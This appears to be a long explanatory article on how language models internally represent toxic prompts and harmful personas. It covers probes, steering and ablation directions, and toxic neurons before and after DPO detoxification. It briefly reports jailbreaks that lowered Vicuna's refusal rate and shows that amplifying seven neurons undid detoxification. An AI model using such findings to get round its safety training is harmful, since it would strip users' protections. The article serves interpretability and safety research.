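# How language models internally represent toxic prompts and harmful personas

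## What it means for a language model to represent toxicity or a persona

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, convert text into long lists of numbers, transform those lists in stages, and convert the result back into text. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies these stages. Some researchers in this field look for numerical patterns that accompany insults and threats, requests for dangerous help, or a hostile or manipulative character in a model's own replies. They also alter those patterns while the model runs to see how the output changes.

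If such patterns exist and are consistent across situations, a developer could use them to flag a dangerous conversation before the model answers, or to notice that training has made a model more hostile before users complain. How consistent they are is still disputed, partly because of loose use of the word "represent", since a pattern can accompany toxic text perfectly without affecting what the model writes next.

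### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program generates a reply one token at a time by picking a token according to those probabilities, appending it to the sequence and running the model again.

Most current models share a design called the transformer, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out step by step. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that depends only on which token it is. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then works on each token by itself. Neither block replaces the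 token's list of numbers. Each computes a new list of the same length and adds it on. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update in one line:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the token's list of numbers after layer l, and a(l) and f(l) are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the last token's list into a score for each word in the vocabulary, and the scores determine each word's probability.

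An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. Many papers call this a representation. The residual stream is the running sum passed from layer to layer for each token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so it produces 131,072 numbers for a single token and about 13 million for a prompt of a hundred tokens. Almost none of these numbers is meaningful to a person on its own.

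Researchers look in the residual stream because it is the only channel through which the parts of the model pass information across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) emphasises. Anything an early layer computes about a prompt must travel through it to affect a later layer. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of a prompt is the only position with access to the whole prompt. This makes it a natural place to look for an overall assessment of the prompt.

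All of this requires access to a model's internals, so most published experiments use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models chosen are usually of moderate size, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Gemma-2-9B-it.

### Wording, requests, responses, refusals and personas

An experimenter needs labeled examples to find toxicity in the residual stream, and the labels determine what the resulting pattern can represent. The five relevant properties occur together in the most shocking examples, but an ordinary example may have only some of them.

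Toxic wording is a property of a text, regardless of who wrote it. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2025) follow earlier work in calling text toxic if it is likely to make people leave a discussion. They label text with the Perspective API, a widely used automatic classifier that scores general toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity, threats and sexually explicit content. Scores for sexually explicit content depend mostly on individual words, while scores for threats depend on context. The team scores the prompt and the model's continuation separately because a model may respond politely to a toxic prompt or produce toxic text from a harmless one. Since a model's output varies between runs, they generate 25 continuations for each prompt and use the highest score to measure the model's worst behavior.

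Whether a request is harmful depends on what it asks for. A polite request for help forging a prescription is harmful but contains no toxic language. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the opposite case, "How to kill a Python process?", which contains a violent verb but asks how to close a computer program.

The same question shows why harmful responses and refusals need separate labels. A correct answer is harmless, but so is a refusal triggered by the word "kill", so a label for harm alone would miss the mistaken refusal. Refusal and harm can also occur together, when a reply opens with a refusal and then gives the forbidden help anyway. *CourtGuard* (2026) lists such replies among the cases where a single safe-or-unsafe verdict loses information.

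Rao and colleagues had three people label each of 1,725 prompt-and-response pairs for harm in the prompt, harm in the response, and refusal. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is unanimity), was 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.50 for harmful responses and 0.72 for refusals. People disagreed a good deal more about what counts as harm than about whether a model had refused. The team settled disputes by majority vote and dropped the items on which no two annotators agreed. Even a classifier that matched the remaining labels perfectly would be reproducing majority votes on which annotators were often split.

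Labels from other models are cheaper, and their quality varies by task in the same way. In an audit of 500 items from the project's training data, GPT-4's labels matched the human majority on 92% of items for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal. Some experiments instead detect refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help", which is less accurate. On a test set of tricky cases, this method scored 71.0 on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. GPT-4 scored 98.1 and the WildGuard classifier 92.8.

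*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) sorts its test prompts into four groups by whether the prompt is harmful and whether the model refuses it. The harmful prompts that the model answers and the benign prompts that it refuses are the valuable groups, because they help separate harmfulness from refusal. Comparing only refused harmful prompts with answered benign ones changes both properties at once, so any pattern found could be due to either.

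A persona is harder to define than any of these. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that nobody has yet defined the term precisely for language models, and that researchers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". They treat a persona as a behavioural disposition, which they specify with a written description and a scoring rubric. Their example for the persona they call evil is a question about a neighbour's lost wallet, full of cash. The evil reply recommends keeping the money and returning the empty wallet. The question is innocent and the reply contains no toxic words, but the reply is evil because of the disposition behind the advice. One reply is weak evidence of a disposition, so the team tests each persona on 20 neutral questions, with 10 replies to each.

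A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait. It also scores coherence, because a heavily manipulated model can produce gibberish, which doesn't meaningfully express any trait. The team compared the judge with human raters, found high agreement, and repeated the scoring with a second judge model. These checks are good practice, but "evil" in such an experiment still means whatever scores high on the rubric for evil.

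### The arithmetic of directions

The most common way to look for a property using two labelled sets of examples, one with the property and one without it, is to compare the model's average activations on each set. Researchers run the model on both sets, average the activations at one layer for each, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a vector that points from one set's average towards the other's. Dividing this vector by its length gives a unit direction, a vector of length 1, which researchers can use to measure new activations or change them.

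The table gives the formulas and a toy case in which each activation has only two numbers. The activations average (3, 1) for examples with the trait and (1, 1) for contrast examples. The new activation x is (2.5, 4).

| Step | Formula | Toy case |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | v = m₊ − m₋ | (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0) |
| Unit direction | r = v / ‖v‖ | (2, 0) / 2 = (1, 0) |
| Projection | p = x · r | 2.5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.5 |
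| Steering | x′ = x + αr | with α = 1: (3.5, 4) |
| Ablation | x′ = x − (x · r)r | (2.5, 4) − (2.5, 0) = (0, 4) |

Projecting an activation onto a trait direction gives a number that serves as a measure of the trait. For example, if the projections average 3 for trait examples and 1 for contrast examples, the midpoint is 2, so a new activation at 2.5 falls on the trait's side. Steering moves this activation further in the same direction, past the trait average. Ablation sets its projection to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

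Projection and ablation can both mislead, even in the toy case. The projection ignores the new activation's second coordinate, which is 4, far from the 1 that both averages share, so it can give a seemingly clear result for an activation quite unlike anything in either set. Ablation does not restore a normal state, because it sets the projection to 0 while the contrast examples, which lack the trait, project to 1. The ablated activation therefore lies further from the trait than a typical example without it.

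The formulas don't specify how strongly to intervene or at which layers, so experimenters must choose both. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B-it with α = 100 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with α = 2.5. Both directions had length 1, so α is hard to interpret without knowing the typical length of the model's activations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues multiply the unit direction by the average length of the activations at that layer, so the coefficient becomes a fraction of that average. Joad and colleagues steered at a single layer but ablated at every layer, a sensible precaution because any later block could add the removed component back.

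Researchers also choose which tokens to average. Joad and colleagues, who built each direction from 32 prompts of each kind, read the activation at a fixed position near the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. This captures the model's state as it is about to answer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use the same formula but average over the tokens of the reply, which captures the model's state while it is already behaving in a certain way, with its own earlier words among the input. Building and checking the directions known as persona vectors from such replies is a separate subject, as is training probes, which are small classifiers that learn a direction from labels instead of subtracting averages.

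### The assumption that concepts are directions

This arithmetic makes sense only if a concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis is appealing because it allows one activation to represent many properties at once without mixing them up. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation that extends far along separate directions for tallness, symmetry, "peak" and perhaps even "Matterhorn".

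The idea goes back to word embeddings, where subtracting "man" from "woman" and adding the result to "king" landed near "queen". In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied it to safety and gave the approach its name. They built directions for concepts including honesty, power-seeking, emotions and harmfulness, typically from 5 to 128 examples. Their usual method differed slightly from difference of means. They paired examples, subtracted within each pair, and took the main axis along which the differences varied. They read directions by projection, steered by adding them, and ablated them by projecting them out. Later work on toxicity and personas still relies on these three operations, though the details have changed.

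*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature as a direction, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, GPT2-small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a feature that isn't represented as a direction can always be counted as one the hypothesis doesn't cover.

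A probe can also miss a direction because the experimenter chose the wrong labels. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear probe could tell black discs from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time. When researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. The activations already contained the information, but the first labels didn't match how the model encoded it. "Toxic" and "evil" are also human categories, and a model may not divide text along the same lines.

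Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation is meaningful only if it specifies the model, the location within it, the feature and the dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. On either view, a toxicity direction found in the middle layers of one Llama model is evidence only about those layers, on text similar to that used to find it. The theory offers little help in generalizing beyond that, because the main mathematical results cover only the last layer, while experiments keep finding the clearest directions in the middle layers. There is no settled explanation for this difference.

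### Three questions for any result

The easiest question to answer is whether the information is present in the activations. If a projection or a probe classifies new examples correctly, the activations contain something that correlates with the label. But activations are computed from the prompt, so the prompt contains that information too. A direction that picks out swearing, for example, may only detect particular swear words.

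A further claim is that the model uses the information. Lee and colleagues point out that papers often conflate this claim with the previous one, though neither implies the other. A probe can find information that no later layer uses, so probe accuracy alone cannot show whether the model uses it, and experimenters have to intervene to find out. Zou and colleagues describe three kinds of intervention, with parallels in biology. Experimenters can stimulate or suppress the pattern and look for a change in behaviour, remove it and measure what the model can no longer do, or remove it and then restore it to see whether the ability returns. Removing the pattern tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient.

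Researchers can test whether a reading taken from the prompt's activations predicts the model's reply by comparing it with what the model goes on to write. Waldis and colleagues do this by training probes on those activations to predict the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations.

Zou and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, could represent an instruction as harmful and still comply with it. They built a harmfulness direction from 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions, and it classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy. They then added jailbreaks, wording designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Vicuna refused 99% of harmful instructions without a jailbreak, 65% with a handwritten one, and 16% with an automatically generated string of near-nonsense. The direction's accuracy stayed above 90% under both attacks, so it was little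 help in predicting whether Vicuna would comply.

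## Training a probe to detect toxic text in activations

Subtracting one average activation from another gives a direction in a single step. Training a probe takes longer because a fitting procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights of a small classifier to bring its predictions as close to the labels as possible. The resulting direction is chosen specifically to separate toxic text from harmless text, and the classifier also estimates the probability that a new text is toxic.

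### Fitting and testing the classifier

Training a probe requires labelled text. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5,000 toxic and 5,000 detoxified sentences from ParaDetox, a public dataset that pairs toxic sentences with detoxified rewrites. Equal numbers make accuracy easier to interpret. If nine in ten texts were harmless, a classifier that labelled everything harmless would be right 90% of the time.

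The researchers then run the language model on each text and save its activations at one layer. This gives one activation per token, but the classifier takes one per text. Palit and colleagues keep the last token's activation, the only one computed from the whole text. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average over all the tokens instead, and so do Waldis and colleagues. The average includes every token, so a single slur can still raise the score, though probably less in a long text than in a short one. The best layer isn't known in advance, so researchers usually train a separate probe at each of several layers and compare them.

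The standard classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and converts the resulting score into a probability:

s = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the activation has two numbers, (2, 1), the weights are (1.5, −0.5) and the bias is −1. The score is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability that the text is toxic is about 0.82. A score of 0 would give a probability of 0.5. The weights form a vector that defines a direction in activation space. Leaving aside the bias, the score is the activation's projection onto that direction, multiplied by the length of the weight vector.

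Fitting the probe means choosing weights that make the training labels probable. If the text in the example is toxic, the penalty is −ln(0.82), or 0.20. If it is harmless, the penalty is −ln(0.18), or 1.70, which is larger because the classifier gave the correct label a probability of only 0.18. The procedure changes each weight in proportion to the error times the matching number in the activation. For a toxic text the error is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, so with a step size of 0.1 the weights become about (1.536, −0.482), the bias becomes −0.982, and the probability for the same text rises to 0.83. After many such steps over thousands of texts, the weights nearly stop changing.

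A single activation in Gemma-2-2B, the small open model that Palit and colleagues study, has 2,304 numbers, so a probe can easily fit accidental patterns in its training examples. Researchers therefore report accuracy only on texts held out from training. Palit and colleagues train on 80% of their sentences and test on the rest. Trying many layers and reporting the best test score still inflates the result, so Oldfield and colleagues use one held-out set to pick the layer and another to measure performance. Their linear probe for harmful requests on Gemma-3-27B reached an F1 of 97.8 on prompts set aside from the training data and 88.0 on the dataset's separate test prompts.

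Some toxicity probes are trained differently. Waldis and colleagues fit a linear model to the Perspective score, which runs from 0 to 1, instead of a yes-or-no label. Palit and colleagues set their weights by difference of means, because they think the resulting directions are more closely tied to a model's output than those that logistic regression finds. All of these probes are linear, so each can only compute a weighted sum.

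### Aligned Probing

The broadest probing study of toxicity is *Aligned Probing*, in which Waldis and colleagues trained more than 100,000 probes on 22 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models come from the OLMo, Llama, Mistral and Aya families, and include base models, chat models and versions that other researchers had detoxified. Six are snapshots of a single OLMo model at different points in its training, so the study covers fewer than 22 independent models.

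The prompts are about 22,000 text fragments from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard dataset for provoking toxic continuations. For each layer, the team averaged the activations over the prompt and, separately, over the model's continuation. They trained probes to predict the toxicity of the prompt or the continuation from either average, which gives four combinations. They scored each probe by the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual toxicity, where 1 is perfect linear agreement and 0 is none. The table shows the highest correlation at any layer, averaged over six base models and six categories of toxicity.

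| Name | Activations from | Toxicity predicted | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt | Prompt | 0.83 |
| Forward | Continuation | Prompt | 0.73 |
| Output | Continuation | Continuation | 0.72 |
| Backward | Prompt | Worst of 25 continuations | 0.67 |

While the model is writing a continuation, its activations carry about as much information about the toxicity of the prompt as about the toxicity of its own words. In these activations, the correlation for prompt toxicity takes six layers to pass 0.60, which is consistent with attention gradually copying the information from the prompt tokens.

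Some of the Backward probes' success at forecasting probably just reflects the toxicity of the prompt, since toxic prompts tend to get toxic continuations. The toxicity scores of prompts and their continuations correlate at 0.27 among toxic prompts and 0.40 among the others.

All the correlations involving prompt activations are strongest in the first third of the layers and then decline. The exact location of the peak depends on the kind of toxicity. The team scored every word of each prompt separately and subtracted the whole prompt's score from that of its most toxic word. By this measure, profanity and sexually explicit text depend on single words, while insults, identity attacks and threats depend more on context. The probes detect the categories that depend on single words more accurately and in earlier layers, while information about identity attacks peaks around layer 7. Vocabulary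 may therefore explain much of an early peak in overall toxicity.

On toxic prompts, the most toxic of 25 continuations scored 0.62 on average for base models and 0.33 for instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow instructions. Models with less toxic output had more information about the prompt's toxicity in their continuation activations, with a correlation of −0.89 between output toxicity and this information across models. On the Backward measure, less toxic models had less information about the toxicity of what they were going to write (a correlation of 0.71). Waldis and colleagues conclude that models are generally less toxic when they "know more about" the toxicity of their input.

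There are reasons to doubt such a general rule. The base models all score between 0.58 and 0.63 on toxic prompts, and the instruction-tuned models between 0.21 and 0.42, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between these two groups. Instruction tuning changes many things about a model, and it could lower toxicity and strengthen the model's encoding of toxicity separately. The detoxified models show the opposite pattern. Training Llama-2 with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another, cut its toxicity score from 0.63 to 0.33, yet the probes found less information about toxicity at every layer. They also found less information about prompt length, which suggests that the training disturbed the activations fairly broadly. When Waldis and colleagues compared categories of toxicity instead of models, they found that models produced more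 toxicity in the categories they encoded more strongly, with correlations of up to 0.81.

To test for causation, the team skipped layers 2 to 10 of the base OLMo model, where toxicity information is strong, one at a time. The toxicity of the model's output rose by 2.0 points on average, evidently on a scale of 0 to 100, by 6.2 points when they skipped layer 7, and by as much as 16 points for profanity. They take this as evidence that information about toxic input helps the model avoid toxic output. The evidence is weak because skipping a layer removes everything it contributes, including anything it adds to grammar or topic. A better test would remove only the direction the probe uses and compare the effect with that of removing an unrelated direction.

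Running OLMo at lower numerical precision barely changed its toxicity or the probe scores. Rewording the instruction to continue a text changed the toxicity of the chat models' output, but barely affected how well a probe could detect the toxicity of the prompt. In the OLMo snapshots, the model's toxicity and the strength of the toxicity information in its activations were close to their final values after 100,000 training steps.

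### Why an accurate probe may read something the model ignores

Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that their probes, like any others, may detect information that the model doesn't use. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who popularised linear probes, compared them to thermometers placed at different points in a network. A thermometer likewise measures the temperature correctly whether or not anything in the room responds to it.

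Because layers add to the residual stream without clearing it, a trace of an offensive word can persist long after the layers have stopped using it. Palit and colleagues point out that a probe can therefore be accurate at a layer that merely retains what earlier layers computed. They don't choose their layer by accuracy alone, but look for the one where the average score of toxic texts rises most steeply. In Gemma-2-2B this is layer 22, near the end, although probes can already detect toxicity in the early layers. Which layer appears to represent toxicity thus depends on the measurement used.

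### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe can also be accurate because it has learned the task from its training labels, with little help from the structure of the activations. Hewitt and Liang devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), working with ELMo, an earlier language model, and tasks such as labelling each word's part of speech.

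For the control task, they replace the real labels with random ones but keep them consistent for each word. "Dog" might get the label for verbs, and it then keeps that label in every sentence. There is no grammar to find in such labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word got which label. The researchers train the same kind of probe on both tasks and subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

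A probe is selective if it scores well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, and its accuracy is then better evidence about the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of low selectivity, which is that researchers cannot tell whether the probe found the property or exploited something else.

Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo were not selective. Linear probes were more selective than multilayer perceptrons, small neural networks with at least one intermediate layer, at similar accuracy in identifying parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did little to improve selectivity. Considering selectivity could also change which layer looked best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but substantially less selective.

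The method assumes that activations cannot contain the answers to a random task, so any success must come from the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this assumption. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a control task that assigned each word a random part of speech, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the study's other tests ranked it the most selective. The conflict would make sense if activations identify the word they belong to, because a probe could then use the word's identity to look up even a random label.

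Waldis and colleagues ran a version of this check for toxicity. They shuffled the toxicity scores among the texts, retrained their linear probes, and found that the probes performed far worse than on the real scores. This rules out the possibility that the probes succeed by memorising arbitrary labels, but leaves open whether they detect anything beyond offensive words. Shuffling also breaks the link between swear words and toxicity scores, so a probe that only spotted swear words would fail on the shuffled scores and pass the check.

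Ruling out a particular shortcut requires a control designed for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will help it reach an answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes still beat the shuffled-label probes by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A toxicity probe could be tested in the same way by shuffling labels only among texts that contain the same offensive word. If the real probe still did better, it would have to be detecting more than the word.

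### Tracing a toxicity probe back to words

In August 2026, Palit and colleagues published a method for tracing which of a model's computations produce a probe's score, and applied it to their toxicity probe for Gemma-2-2B. The probe classified 90.0% of held-out sentences correctly at layer 22. The team measured this accuracy using a statistically adjusted version of the probe's direction, but used the plain difference of means for the tracing.

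Palit and colleagues first replace the model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the blocks' outputs as a sum of a few active features drawn from a very large set. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as place names. The team then holds the attention pattern and other variable parts of the computation fixed, so that they can calculate each feature's influence on later features by multiplication and addition. They trace these influences to explain the probe's score, whereas earlier work traced them to explain why a model chose a particular next word.

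For 100 prompts, they recorded which of 100 strongly active features were present and used only this list to predict how far the probe's score was above or below its threshold. They tested each prediction on prompts left out of the fitting. The Spearman correlation, which compares the rankings of the predicted and actual scores, was above 0.66 at every layer and peaked at 0.86 at layer 10. Most of the predictive power came from two features in the first layer of the transcoder, each present in about half the prompts. One responds to derogatory words about people's intelligence or sanity, and the other to strong expletives and slurs. When either is active, the predicted score changes by more than 17 points.

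A short list of features, dominated by two word detectors, nearly reproduces the probe's ranking of texts. The training data helps explain this. Palit and colleagues chose ParaDetox because both sentences in a pair have the same topic, which they argue isolates the intent to harm. But detoxifying a sentence also removes its offensive wording, so wording is the most consistent difference between the toxic and detoxified sentences.

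The feature descriptions also deserve some caution. The feature labeled as detecting expletives and slurs was also active in 87 of 100 film reviews, about equally for praise and criticism. It evidently responds to something broader than its label, perhaps emphatic or informal language. A sample of 100 prompts is also small for a model with 100 predictors, even when the model is tested on prompts left out of the fitting.

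For each of 50 prompts, the team also identified the features that contributed to the probe's score and those that contributed to the next token, then removed features that appeared in only one of the two lists. Removing about 190 features found only in the probe's list lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing about 347 found only in the next token's list changed that token every time but barely changed the probe's score. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.2-1B.

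This is direct evidence that much of the information an accurate toxicity probe uses can be irrelevant to what the model writes next. The separation is partly a product of the method, because the team chose features for each group that were absent from the other list. About 166 other features appeared in both lists, and removing them lowered the score by 66 points and changed the next token for 38% of the prompts. The experiment also tested only the next token, so it would not detect a feature that has no effect there but changes the tone of a reply fifty words later.

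### Quoted and reclaimed slurs

Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes an abusive message and then continues with "The platform...". A model can process the abuse and still predict a harmless next word such as "removed". A probe that responds to individual words will score the report highly because the quoted message contains a slur. That score is correct if the label means "contains toxic wording", but wrong if it means that the report's author is being abusive or that the continuation will be toxic.

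Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves with pride or affection, are harder to classify. There may be no quotation marks or reporting verb to signal a different use, and the same word from an outsider could be an attack. A classifier would need information about who is speaking and to whom, which the text may not supply. A slur detector can also make the opposite error and miss toxic text. For example, "I know which school your daughter goes to" can be a threat, but it contains no word that would trigger the detector.

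The toy classifier shows how such mistakes arise. Suppose the first number in the activation measures the presence of a slur, and the second measures signs that someone is quoting it. An insult at (2, 1) scores 1.5, as before. A news report quoting the same insult, at say (2, 3), scores 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, a probability of 0.62. The signs of quotation lower the score, but the probe still classifies the text as toxic. A linear probe can only subtract a fixed amount for each unit of quotation, whether or not the text contains a slur. It can handle the case correctly only if the language model has already combined the two features into a separate direction, such as one for "abuse by this speaker".

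Better labels would help somewhat. Probes trained on Perspective scores, like those of Waldis and colleagues, inherit Perspective's mistakes. If Perspective rates a quoted slur as toxic, a probe that agrees will look accurate. Ordinary held-out data also hides the problem, because most texts containing slurs are abusive. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) recommends building deliberate test cases into probing datasets. For toxicity, these would include slurs used as insults, the same slurs in quotation, insults without slurs, and neutral sentences on the same topics.

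### What more flexible classifiers add

In a nonlinear classifier, one number's effect on the score can depend on another number. Adding the term −0.5 × x₁ × x₂ to the toy score lowers the insult at (2, 1) to 0.5, which is still classified as toxic with a probability of 0.62, and lowers the quotation at (2, 3) to −2.5, a probability of 0.08. Oldfield and colleagues build classifiers from terms like this one, which multiply together up to five numbers from the activation. They compared these classifiers with linear probes and multilayer perceptrons at flagging harmful requests, not toxic wording. The table gives F1 scores on test prompts, averaged over five training runs.

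| Model | Linear probe | Multilayer perceptron | Polynomial classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B base | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The largest average gain over a linear probe is 1.35 points, and for the Qwen model there is almost none. The team reports larger gains in accuracy, up to 10%, on particular categories of harmful prompt in some models. A polynomial classifier can also save computation by computing the linear part first, stopping if the answer is already clear, and adding further terms only for doubtful prompts. This gave results close to the full classifier's with little more computation than a linear probe needs.

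The extra flexibility is a drawback for someone who wants to understand the language model. *On the data requirements of probing* notes that larger probes need more training data and may learn the task themselves, which is the problem that control tasks are meant to expose. If a multilayer perceptron recognises quoted slurs where a linear probe fails, the probe itself may have combined information about the slur and the quotation that the language model never put together. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to catch abusive messages.

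The best reported results for toxic prompts come from a much larger classifier, ToxicDetector, described in *Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024). It takes the last token's activation at every layer, multiplies these activations element by element with those for short descriptions of toxic aims, and passes the products to a five-layer perceptron with about 300 million parameters. Averaged over seven Llama, Vicuna and Gemma models, ToxicDetector classified 96.4% of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts correctly and wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless ones, compared with 88.8% and 8.5% for Perspective, which uses only the text. None of the six other detectors tested was a linear probe on the same activations, so the improvement could come from the perceptron, the use of every layer or the added descriptions.

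## Tracing toxic output to neurons, attention heads and weights

A probe reads the residual stream after many parts of the model have written to it, so it can't show which parts make the output toxic. To find out, researchers measure what a single part writes, work out which words this favours, then suppress the part and see how the output changes. The part may be an attention head, one of several units in an attention block that each bring in different information from earlier tokens. It may also be a neuron, one of the thousands of units in a feed-forward block, or a single weight, one of the model's billions of parameters.

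### From a neuron to the words it favours

Each neuron has two lists of numbers. Its key vector, k, determines how strongly it responds to the incoming activation x. Its value vector, v, is what it writes to the residual stream, multiplied by that response. The output of the feed-forward block is the sum over all its neurons:

f(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers near zero, often slightly below it. Newer models such as Llama compute the response m in a more complicated way, but the sum has the same form.

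The model's final matrix holds a list of numbers for each word, and a word's score is the dot product of its list with the residual stream. Researchers can apply the same matrix to a neuron's value vector alone to see how the neuron directly changes each word's score. Suppose the value vector is (2, −1), the list for some insult is (1.5, 0.5) and the list for "friend" is (−0.5, 1). The dot products are 2.5 and −2, so at a response of 0.8 the neuron adds 2.0 to the insult's score and subtracts 1.6 from the score for "friend". At a response of −0.1, it slightly lowers the insult's score and slightly raises the score for "friend". This calculation leaves out any indirect effect the neuron may have by changing what later layers compute.

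A neuron whose output favours insults, or that responds mainly to toxic text, correlates with toxicity, but switching it off may change little because other neurons have much the same effect. If toxicity does fall, it may be because the intervention damaged the model's ability to generate text.

### The toxic neurons of GPT-2

Later work on toxic neurons builds on and disputes *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Lee, Bai and colleagues. They studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019 with 24 layers and 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's activations for online comments that people had labelled toxic or not, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest in direction to the probe. Several of these neurons made swear words more likely. One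 in layer 12 made "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant" more likely, and one in layer 16 did the same for "disgrace" and "coward".

They subtracted a multiple of one of these vectors from the last layer's residual stream while GPT-2 continued 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text. The average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.305 with a single neuron's vector and to 0.245 with the probe's direction. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only slightly. Subtracting a neuron's vector differs from switching the neuron off, because the subtraction happens whether or not the neuron is active and also cancels whatever other components have written in the same direction. The result therefore shows that the direction affects the choice of words, but not that this neuron is responsible for the toxicity.

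Lee and colleagues then trained GPT-2 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and toxicity fell to 0.208. The training barely changed the model's parameters. Every set had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The toxic value vectors remained, but their neurons responded less. The team proposes that many tiny changes in earlier layers add up to an offset that shifts the residual stream away from the key vectors that used to trigger these neurons. To check this, they multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about where it had started, with no loss of fluency. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's capacity for toxic text without removing it, which would help explain why safety training is so easy to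 undo.

The test with seven neurons shows that amplifying them tenfold can produce toxic text, but it doesn't establish that the training worked by quieting them. The training data may also have favoured this explanation, because the team used the same probe to generate the toxic continuations and to pick out the toxic neurons.

### Why suppressing toxic neurons does so little

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the explanation directly with activation patching. They took the original model and set the responses of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO, without patching any other neurons. If DPO works by quieting these neurons, patching them should reproduce most of its effect. The table gives toxicity scores on the same 1,199 prompts, this time from the Detoxify classifier.

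| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, and about 3% or less in the other two models. The rest comes from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. In each model, DPO shifted the output of 52 to 58% of neurons away from the toxicity direction and the output of the others towards it, leaving a modest net reduction.

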